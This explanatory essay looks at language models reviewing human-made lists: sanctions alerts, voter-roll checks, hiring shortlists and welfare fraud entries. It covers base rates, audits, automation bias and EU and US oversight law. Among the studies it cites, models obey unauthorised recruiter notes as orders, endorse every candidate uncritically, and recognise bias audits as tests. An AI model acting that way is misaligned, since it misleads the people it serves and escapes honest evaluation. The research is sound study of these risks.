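If the bank sets its threshold at 80%, it stops the innocent Orlin and misses the real Orlov, while at 70% it stops both. Banks have good reason to choose the lower threshold, since missing a sanctioned person can bring heavy penalties, but they get many false alerts as a result. Better methods take account of pronunciation and of how common a name is, but banks still have to trade missed matches against false alerts.

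Each match above the threshold becomes an *alert*. An analyst compares dates of birth, nationalities, addresses and passport numbers, then clears the alert or passes it to a colleague who may block the payment or report the customer. Money-laundering alerts reach analysts in much the same way, but they usually start from a pattern of payments instead of a name.

The scoring program does not use a language model. Banks and their software suppliers now also use language models for the analyst's step, where a model can read the alert and the customer's file, summarise the evidence and recommend clearing or escalating. The alert is then an earlier verdict, because it marks the customer as possibly the listed person. A note that a colleague cleared the same customer last year is another earlier verdict, and the opposite one. Both could affect the model's recommendation, as the label did in the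 label-flip test on matching records.

### Matching by number

Matching on a number avoids confusion between similar names, but it can still attach outdated information to the right person. US states can check their voter rolls with SAVE, a federal service that looks up citizenship and immigration status. Since 2025, states have been able to submit many voters at once and search by Social Security number. This database lookup needs no AI model.

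Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their Social Security records don't always change when they naturalize. A lookup can therefore find the right person but wrongly report her as a noncitizen. This error is more like the Minab school case than the Lindqvist case, because the record was once correct.

Even a small share of outdated records can produce more false flags than correct ones. In a hypothetical state, 150,000 registered voters are naturalised citizens, and 2% of them are still recorded as foreign. The lookup wrongly flags these 3,000 citizens. If the roll also includes 500 non-citizens and the lookup finds them all, six out of seven flags are still wrong. Only the naturalisation records could distinguish the two groups.

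### Why rare matches make both answers risky

Suppose a language model reviews a bank's 10,000 sanctions alerts, only 10 of which concern people who are on the list. The model clears 95% of the false alerts but wrongly clears 10% of the true matches. These rates are hypothetical, and they are fairly good.

| | True matches | False alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
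| Model confirms | 9 | 500 | 509 |
| Model clears | 1 | 9,490 | 9,491 |

Each alert matches a customer to a listed person, so clearing the alert means marking that match as wrong. The model's correction rate is therefore 95%. Its false alarm rate is 10%, where a false alarm is a sanctioned customer whom the model lets through.

The model's confirmation is weak evidence on such a list. Only 9 of the 509 customers it confirms are really sanctioned, or 1.8%, compared with 0.1% of all alerts before the review. An analyst who knows that the model is "95% accurate" may wrongly think a confirmed customer is almost certainly sanctioned. The model will also have written a reason for confirming each of the 500 who are not sanctioned.

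Errors are much rarer among the cleared customers. Only one of the 9,491 is sanctioned, but that person is one of the ten sanctioned people the bank was looking for. They may also be harder to catch next year if the bank's system suppresses repeat alerts on cleared customers.

Overall accuracy does not reveal either problem. The model makes 501 mistakes in 10,000 alerts, so it is right 95% of the time. A program that cleared every alert would catch no one, yet it would make only 10 mistakes and be right 99.9% of the time.

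An ordinary audit could easily miss a bad model too. Suppose the model wrongly clears five of the ten true matches instead of one, and the bank has an expert re-examine 1,000 cleared alerts at random. The sample covers about 10.5% of the cleared alerts, so the chance that it contains none of the five is about 0.895⁵, or 57%. Even if the expert makes no mistakes, the audit would more likely than not miss that the model clears half of the sanctioned customers. The bank can learn more by adding known true matches to the alerts.

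### How an AI review can help innocent people

The same numbers also support using a model. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, 10,000 alerts take 1,667 hours. Five analysts each working seven hours a day would need almost ten weeks, and Sergei Orlin's payment might wait for most of that time. If the model clears 9,491 alerts first, the analysts can finish the other 509 in two and a half days.

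Analysts who know that 999 of every 1,000 alerts are false may start clearing them by habit. If they miss two of the ten true matches, the model in the example does better, since it misses only one. A bank should compare the model with its analysts' actual record, which requires putting known matches into their queue as well.

The bank can limit the risk by letting the model clear an alert only when a specific fact rules out the match. If Orlin's verified passport shows he is 30 years younger than the listed man, the model can cite both dates of birth and close the case. If the listed entry has no date of birth, the alert should go to an analyst. This will clear fewer than 95% of the false alerts, but the reasons will be easy to verify, and someone can reopen a case if a fact turns out to be wrong.

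A model might also have helped with FSV. Given access to closed investigations, it could have looked for people whom investigators had cleared and proposed removing the suspicion from their records, work that staff had not done for years. Wrongly removing an entry would have done some harm, but according to an internal memo from 2019, the tax authority had almost no idea what share of its reports led to a fine or a criminal case. Removing a disproved suspicion would have lost the authority little of known value, and it could have spared the person extra checks or the refusal of a payment plan.

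## Hiring shortlists

The Dutch fraud list harmed people whose names were on it, whereas a hiring shortlist often harms people whom it leaves out.

Employers can use a language model at several points after people have acted. It can re-rank a recruiter's shortlist, condense interviewers' notes for the hiring manager, or score new applicants by how closely they resemble past hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes prototypes that combine CVs, job descriptions, interview transcripts and recruiters' feedback in one assessment. Many employers also use software to sort applications before a recruiter reads them, but in that case the software makes the list and people check it.

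### Twenty names out of 200

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and ten in each group are strong candidates. A recruiter skims the CVs, unintentionally favours men, and shortlists 20 people. A model then re-ranks the 20 perfectly, and the employer interviews the top eight.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Strong applicants | 10 | 10 |
| On the recruiter's shortlist | 15 | 5 |
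| Strong applicants on the shortlist | 9 | 3 |
| Interviewed after perfect re-ranking | 6 | 2 |

All eight interviewees are strong, so the employer has no reason to suspect a problem. But the recruiter dropped eight other strong applicants, seven of them women, and the model never saw their CVs, so a better model would not have helped them. If the recruiter was equally likely to pick any of the strong men, and equally likely to pick any of the strong women, the best man had a 90% chance of reaching the shortlist and the best woman had a 30% chance.

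The employer could instead ask the model to read the 180 rejected CVs. Suppose it picks out six of the eight strong applicants and wrongly picks 10% of the other 172, or about 17 people. The recruiter rereads those 23 CVs and can recover six strong applicants. A random 23 of the rejected CVs would include about one. Even a mediocre model can therefore be more useful for checking the rejected CVs than a perfect model would be for checking the shortlist.

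### Recruiters' notes and scores in the prompt

In another invented case, an interviewer notes that a nurse left her last job after four months. She had a four-month contract, but the note doesn't mention it. The model's summary reads "short tenure raises questions about commitment". To the manager, the summary seems to confirm the note, but it only restates the note and adds a guess about what it means.

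The order of the notes may also matter. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined how GPT-4o combined several reviewers' opinions of an academic paper into one verdict. Across 50 papers, the first review had a weight of 0.255 in GPT-4o's verdicts and 0.193 in those of human committees. Interview notes differ from paper reviews, and GPT-4o is an old model, but an employer that always puts notes from the recruiter's first phone call at the top of the file may be giving that call extra influence.

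Kapetanovic and colleagues found that most models marked work down after seeing a failing score, and a recruiter's score is the same kind of earlier verdict. Researchers could test for this effect in hiring by attaching a recruiter's biased rating to CVs of known quality and counting how often the model corrects it. No published study appears to have done this.

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how AI models check a hiring shortlist. In its hiring test, the best candidate met three criteria (education, experience and skills) and each rival met only two. The researchers then added a false cue to one rival's CV, such as a claim that the chief executive highly recommended them. They ran similar tests on shopping and the review of academic papers, with models including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The false cues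 often misled the models, even though the models could identify the best option.

Tang and colleagues deliberately kept the gap between candidates narrow, so the false cue would probably sway the models less when one candidate was far ahead. A chief executive's recommendation is also arguably relevant, and many human recruiters would give it some weight. The false cue helped a weaker candidate, whereas a prejudiced rating may hold back a strong one. The study gives reason to expect that models would absorb a recruiter's bias, but it doesn't measure how much.

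A model can also treat a recruiter's comment as an order. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had users without the necessary authority ask a model to waive a requirement, shortlist someone regardless of qualifications, or reject a qualified applicant. Without safeguards, these requests succeeded about 65% of the time. Telling the model who was allowed to make exceptions, and labelling who wrote each piece of text, could reduce this to 1%. Unless the prompt makes clear that notes are only evidence, a model may therefore follow a note such as "push this one through" as an instruction, not just be biased by it when reading the CV.

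### The order of the candidates

An employer that deletes the recruiter's scores may still pass them on to the model by leaving the candidates in order of score. The order in which a model reads CVs affects which ones it prefers.

Roy and colleagues showed four open-weight models pairs of CVs in both orders. All four chose the stronger CV more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. When the models picked one of four candidates, they also chose the strongest most often when it came last.

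Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. They asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank groups of four applicants. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places on average (plausible range 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to one first-listed applicant in nine moving up a place. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) also describes earlier work in which models making recommendations favoured items near the top of the list.

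The studies used different models and tasks, so the reason they disagree is unclear. An employer can't assume that its own model has the same bias as either group. If the model scores candidates higher for appearing early in the list, it will partly repeat the recruiter's ranking and seem to confirm it. If it scores later candidates higher, it will mark down the recruiter's favourites just because they were listed first.

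Shuffling the list removes the link between a CV's position and the recruiter's ranking. The employer can have the model rank the list several times in different random orders and average the results, or compare two candidates in both orders and call it a tie if the model's choice changes. Scoring each CV separately avoids the problem, at least if the employer starts a new conversation for each one.

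### Past hires as the standard

Amazon built an experimental tool that ranked CVs. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports that the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon abandoned it in 2018 after internal audits found gender bias, according to *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025). The tool predated today's language models and scored applicants itself instead of checking a recruiter's list, but it is the standard example of how software can learn an old prejudice from data without anyone writing a rule.

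Any model that learns from past hiring decisions faces the same difficulty. The records show whom recruiters chose, who may not be the people who would have done the job well. A company can find out that some of its hires were mistakes because it sees them work, but it almost never finds out that it was wrong to reject someone. Zhao and Wei add that records of behaviour mix up qualifications with preference and exposure. A recruiter can't choose someone whose application never appeared on the screen, but the data will look as if the recruiter had rejected that person.

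Testing the model against recruiters' decisions hides the errors it shares with them. If recruiters judge 80% of applicants correctly, a model that copies all their decisions will agree with them 100% of the time, while a model that never makes a mistake will agree only 80% of the time. An employer that chooses software by how often it agrees with its own recruiters will therefore choose the model that repeats their mistakes.

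### How well models compare CVs

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write a CV that met every requirement of a job. They then made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding one to three preferred ones. They therefore knew the better candidate in each pair in advance, without relying on recruiters' judgments. They asked nine models to choose the better CV or decline to choose.

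| Model | One qualification differs | Two differ | Three differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The ranges show results for CVs written by two different models. Most of the mistakes were refusals to choose, which do little harm if a person then reads both CVs. If the employer demands a strict ranking, the model has to put one first anyway. On real, anonymised CVs that people had posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average.

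These models date from 2025 or earlier, but not all newer ones do well. Roy and colleagues made 210 CVs for 14 jobs in the same way and asked their four models which qualifications each CV contained. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the missing requirements and MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

The form of the question also made a large difference. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original CV an average score of 72.0 out of 100 and the version without three required qualifications 59.5. When Roy and colleagues asked only whether to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted both versions every time. An employer using the yes-or-no question would have a correction rate of zero on those CVs, although the model's scores partly distinguished the two versions. Each model needs its own cut-off score, because the score that best matched a "shortlist" answer ranged from 53 to 73 across models.

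Some models rarely reject candidates. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models acting as a human resources manager read completed questionnaires, and none rated any candidate "Not Recommended". GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat rated every candidate "Strongly Recommend", so a recruiter who used either model to check a shortlist would see everyone on it endorsed.

Models may also be biased towards their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated hiring rounds in which a model judged CV summaries written by people against versions it had written itself. Candidates with the model's version were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. If a recruiter uses a model to tidy up the profiles of a few favourites and then uses the same model to rank everyone, the favourites may rank higher because of the tidying alone.

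### Where software may do better than recruiters

Recruiters are not a neutral standard. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a field experiment at 108 large US companies, which called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of identical profiles per model. GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) favoured White names by 2.12 points. The later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender, so on this measure it treated applicants more evenly than the companies did.

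Other evidence on bias is mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran compared applicants of four races in hiring, lending and medical triage and found no reliable difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons. But *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. That study stated each candidate's characteristics instead of hinting at them with a name.

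A model with the opposite bias to the recruiter's does not correct the recruiter's mistakes. For example, it may move every woman up a shortlist, including those the recruiter had judged fairly.

Roy and colleagues also cite research on actual hiring by Hoffman and co-authors (2018), who studied companies that used job tests to recommend candidates. When managers overrode the recommendations, the people they hired tended to leave sooner. This supports giving a consistent, structured assessment more weight than a manager's instinct. But the recommendations came from tests, not from a language model reading CVs, and the fact that employees stayed longer doesn't necessarily mean they worked better. The advantage also depends on the assessment being sound, since experiments show that recruiters follow biased AI advice too.

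If a structured assessment is better than the recruiter's first impression, using it only to re-rank the recruiter's shortlist wastes most of its value. The employer would gain more by assessing all 200 applicants this way and comparing the resulting list with the recruiter's before rejecting anyone.

### What a bias audit can find

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day. Gao and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring. A Connecticut law that came into effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

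A common audit measure is the *impact ratio*, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. In the example with 200 applicants, the model passed 6 of the 15 shortlisted men and 2 of the 5 shortlisted women. Both rates are 40%, so the model's impact ratio is 1.0. Over the whole process, 6% of male applicants and 2% of female applicants reached an interview, a ratio of 0.33. An audit of the model alone would correctly clear it, and the employer might then think the whole hiring process was fair.

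An audit of the whole process would reveal that disparity, but auditors would have to compare the overall ratio with the model's own to trace the disparity to the recruiter. Neither ratio would reveal errors that fall equally on men and women. If interviewers misread one man's contract and one woman's, and both lose the job, the selection rates can stay equal. Castleman and colleagues argue more generally that a tool can treat groups equally and still choose the wrong people, so auditors need to test for both equal treatment and accuracy.

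Auditors also have difficulty testing models with CVs that are identical except for the name. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what such a comparison was for, the models described it as a test for bias or fairness 89% of the time. The models also tied every group of identical candidates. They tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood too, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But an auditor can't learn from these ties how a model ranks candidates who really differ.

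Summaries are even harder to audit. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that the evaluative wording of model-written CV summaries varied with the applicant's name and made later hiring judgments less stable. An audit that counts only who was selected could miss this, especially if the changes help some applicants in a group and hurt others.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent US lawsuit over AI in hiring concerns software that sorts applicants for employers, not a model that checks a recruiter's finished shortlist. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a human resources software company, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could plausibly be the employers' agent because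 they might have delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal test at that stage as a low bar. Workday had told the court that its system handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). That figure covers everyone employers turned down through the system, so it doesn't show how many people the AI features affected. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed part of the age claim.

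More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that recruiters and managers made the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored or sorted them. It also says the applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

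That last comparison is weak evidence for Workday. Most applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI, so similar stories from both groups of employers can't show whether the software changed anyone's chances. The argument about missing evidence is stronger, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a program ranked them low or a recruiter passed them over. Only records of each step, kept for rejected applicants as well as successful ones, could show which happened. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

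## What people do with a list that an AI has confirmed

Workday's defence depends on the claim that recruiters and managers made the decisions. The welfare office's caseworker also made her own decision about R. Lindqvist. The laundering was complete only when she treated the model's review as a reason to trust the entry. Most of the evidence on whether people commonly do this comes from medical studies in which researchers ask someone for a diagnosis and then show them an AI's opinion.

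### Advice that matches a person's own view

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases and recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants were more likely to trust and accept recommendations that matched their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. Such scepticism might help professionals catch a faulty AI's mistakes, but it might also lead them to ignore a good AI's corrections.

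Trusting advice because it matches your own view is not always a bias. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on questions with three options, and an equally reliable adviser works independently. If the two agree, they have about an 82% chance of being right. If they disagree, the person's chance of being right falls to about 43%. Agreement should therefore raise the person's confidence, and disagreement should lower it by nearly as much.

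Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested both reactions with 81 people. Each participant read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation that they believed came from an AI, and answered again. The recommendation matched four of each person's choices and differed from the other four, whatever the person had chosen.

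| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to the final decision | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The small average change after disagreement combines two reactions. People who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points of confidence, while people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Both changes were much smaller than the gain after agreement.

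The agreement contained no information, because the voice would have endorsed any diagnosis in those four cases. A checker that repeats the list also endorses whatever is on it. The participants didn't know this, so it was reasonable for them to become somewhat more confident. The caseworker was in the same position. But Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score any answer as right or wrong, so their experiment can't show whether people react differently when the AI agrees with a mistake.

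### When the AI agrees with a mistake

Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) give separate figures for the two kinds of agreement in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*. In their study, 109 doctors judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. At least two weeks later, they judged the same lesions again with advice from an AI that explained its answers and was right 80.4% of the time.

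| Doctor's first diagnosis | AI's advice | Cases | Doctor kept the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 853 | 795 (93%) |
| Wrong | Agreed | 150 | 131 (87%) |
| Right | Disagreed | 146 | 82 (56%) |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 359 | 160 (45%) |

When the AI agreed, the doctors kept wrong diagnoses almost as often as right ones. They corrected 55% of their mistakes when the AI disagreed and 13% when it agreed. The figures don't show how many mistakes the doctors would have corrected on a second look without AI, so agreement may not have caused all of this difference.

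The AI's agreement was still useful evidence. The doctors were wrong in 34% of their first diagnoses, but in only 15% of those the AI agreed with. The AI's advice also raised their overall accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a larger project on lung cancer, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that both specialists and other doctors made better predictions with AI support.

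But agreement on the skin lesions was weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than agreement with an independent checker would have been. Wies and colleagues describe the doctors' and the AI's correctness as independent, because the doctors gave their first diagnoses without seeing the AI's advice. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the doctors and the AI would have shared about 100 errors, and 11% of the diagnoses they agreed on would have been wrong. They actually shared 150 errors, apparently because some lesions misled both.

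The 15 strongest doctors did worse with the AI, going from 26 mistakes in 205 cases to 38, while the 20 weakest improved from 145 mistakes in 272 cases to 99. Part of both changes may be due to chance, since people picked for unusually good or bad results tend to move towards the average next time.

Researchers call an AI's agreement with a person's mistake *false confirmation*. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the doctors revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

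Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts' average confidence in their final answer was 3.87 out of 5 when a wrong AI estimate was close to their own wrong estimate, and 3.24 when it was further away. The two groups contained different images, so the experts may also have been more confident because some images looked clearer. Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI overall, but their reliance depended less on whether it agreed with them, so a rushed caseworker might accept a model's answer whether or not it matched their own.

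Wrong AI advice can make people less accurate but more confident. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, it lowered general practitioners' rate of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and raised their confidence by 5.7 points.

### Whether anyone looks again

A caseworker who feels more confident could still open the identity register, but the decision times in the symptom experiment suggest that people think less after an AI agrees with them. Higher confidence may also make them harder to correct later. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from an AI's. More confident participants were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, apparently per point on a five-point confidence scale). At that rate, someone with a 50% chance of switching would have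 a 37% chance if they were one point more confident.

Together, these experiments suggest that an early confirmation could weaken the effect of a later warning. But the second experiment had only 27 participants and didn't artificially raise anyone's confidence, so researchers would still need to test this prediction.

A checker's stated confidence can also affect how confident people are. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), the average gap between people's confidence and the AI's stated confidence shrank from 7.9 points to 3.0 after people saw the AI's advice. Reading that Lindqvist "appears to have concealed long-term employment", followed by priority 5, may therefore make the caseworker more certain than the file justifies. Adding a mild doubt to the text may not help much, since most readers in the Prolific study did not respond to indirect objections.

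People sometimes reject an AI's accusation when they should accept it, as *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports in its title. But on a list that people made, the accusation comes from a colleague and the AI only supports it, so a caseworker who would resist an AI's own accusation might still accept this one.

Warning people about an AI's error rate can help them avoid repeating its mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people given no information made errors 29% of the time, compared with 20% for those told only that it was "80% correct" and 13% for those told that it was "20% wrong". The warning didn't noticeably affect performance when the AI was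 right. An office whose checker catches 40% of wrong entries could print "This check misses six in ten errors" beside every confirmation.

### The University of Washington hiring experiment

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment on how people follow biased AI advice in hiring. It covers 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, then chose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two equally qualified candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The jobs included eight high-status and eight low-status occupations.

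Participants first chose without AI. In later rounds they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Some participants saw biases that matched common stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the reverse. Counting the round without AI, this made six conditions. The results for high-status jobs were:

| AI recommendations | Chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates |
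|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% |
| Recommended only non-White candidates | 9% |

When hiring for low-status jobs, participants followed severely biased AI recommendations about 85% of the time. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices in some conditions. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations. The paper supports this remedy less strongly, because none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

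The experiment tested AI advice in general, not an AI's confirmation of a person's own list. Participants saw the recommendations while they were reading the CVs and had no earlier shortlist to defend. The four main candidates were also equally qualified, so nobody had to pass over a better candidate to follow the AI. A recruiter with a clear favourite might be more likely to resist the AI's advice. Even so, the results cast doubt on whether a person with the final say will remove bias passed on by an AI.

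### How responsibility thins out

At the welfare office, the analyst may include a doubtful match because he expects the model's review to catch any mistake. But the model is instructed only to give a reason and a priority. The caseworker then sees the analyst's suspicion and a review that supports it, and treats these as two endorsements. The analyst and the caseworker both rely on a check that nobody asked the model to do, so nobody compares the identity numbers.

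Analysts can cancel the benefit of a review by relying on it. Suppose they become less careful once they know that a model will review their list, and the share of wrong entries rises from 5% to 8%. If the checker that is influenced by their verdicts catches 40% of the wrong entries and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones, 5.1% of the entries it confirms are wrong. Had the analysts stayed careful and used no checker, 5.0% of their list would have been wrong.

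These numbers are invented, and no experiment described here measures how much less careful people become. But the false assumption behind them has caused real harm. In 1999, military planners believed the CIA had verified the building in Belgrade that turned out to be the Chinese embassy. An office can make this mistake less likely by stating what each check covered, such as "Priority assigned. Identity not checked."

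### The case for a recorded check

A supporter of AI checks could reply that they leave a better audit trail than most human checks. The second fingerprint examiner in the Mayfield case left no notes on his reasoning, and the Dutch tax authority could not trace the origin of about 100,000 records on its fraud list. With a model, an office can save the exact instructions, input and answer for every entry. In Lindqvist's case, an investigator could see within minutes that the file contained no identity numbers and that nobody had asked the model whether she belonged on the list. The EU's AI Act also treats record-keeping as a safeguard, including it in Recital 66 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) among the requirements for high-risk systems.

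This is a good reason to keep full records, but they mostly help after someone has suffered harm and complained. A record containing only the words "AI review completed" may make matters worse, because it preserves the endorsement without showing what the review covered. The model's written reasons may not supply that information, since they seldom include the source labels that influenced the model.

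A permanent record may also make people less willing to overrule the AI. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study, examined eight chest X-rays that an AI had wrongly marked as abnormal. Radiologists made the same mistake 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they saw the AI's result but expected it to be deleted, and 86.0% when they expected it to stay on file. Seeing the result accounted for most of the increase. A radiologist who overrules a saved result may worry about how the file will look if the AI proves right. The welfare office could reduce that pressure by also recording the caseworker's reasons, whether or not she agrees with the model.

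### What the law asks of the person who approves

An EU court case shows how nobody may be able to explain a decision to the person it affects. A lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It said its clients made the actual decisions. But a lender usually can't explain the score either, because it doesn't have that information.

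In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, legislation authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

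The ruling places these duties mainly on whoever produces the score and doesn't tell a loan officer how to review it. But under the ruling, a person's final approval doesn't make the score mere advice if a low score almost always leads to refusal. The same argument could apply to a welfare office that stops payments whenever the model assigns priority 5. The office could answer that the decision wasn't based solely on automated processing because a human analyst raised the suspicion first, and the ruling doesn't settle whether that answer is correct.

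The AI Act deals with oversight more directly. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and override it. Companies and offices must make this possible for an approver, but the article doesn't require the approver to recheck every entry.

For remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by their face, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer, so the two may still influence each other.

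These oversight rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, take effect on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. Compliance may be hard to judge even after the rules take effect, because it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out.

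The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, but the law of war places a duty directly on the people who approve attacks. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that states widely recognise this rule as binding custom. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available.

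Under US doctrine, targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander share responsibility for verification, and officers should not simply accept a database label. Just Security suggests that if an AI tool used the outdated label for the Minab school without checking it, the tool could have given the mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence".

An officer who sincerely believed a target list that an AI had confirmed would probably not be guilty of a war crime, which generally requires intent. But US military law also punishes dereliction of duty, including negligently failing to perform a duty that the officer knew or should have known about. The AI's confirmation might help show that the officer believed the target was military, but it would not show that the officer had done everything feasible to verify that.

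## How to test a checker for the errors it lets through

Before an office can warn its caseworkers how many errors a check misses, it has to run the check on entries whose right answers it already knows. The welfare office could do this with a few hundred closed cases, a set of planted mistakes, and a program that sends each case to the model several times, changing one thing each time.

### Building the test list

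The office first picks cases that investigators settled from original records, such as payroll files and the identity register. It leaves most of them alone and plants an error in each of the others. The seeded errors should resemble mistakes that the office really makes:

- a stale fact, such as wages that ended before the claimant applied for benefits
- mistaken identity, such as another woman's wages
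- a wrong category, such as a tax refund recorded as pay
- an unsupported reason, such as a note that the claimant hid income when the file shows only a new bank account

For these four kinds, the file must contain something that exposes the error, such as two different identity numbers. The office then adds a fifth group whose errors only outside evidence can reveal, as in R. Lindqvist's case. It runs this group once without the identity register, when the right answer is "the file does not show this", and once with it. If the model fails without the register and succeeds with it, the office needs better data more than a better model.

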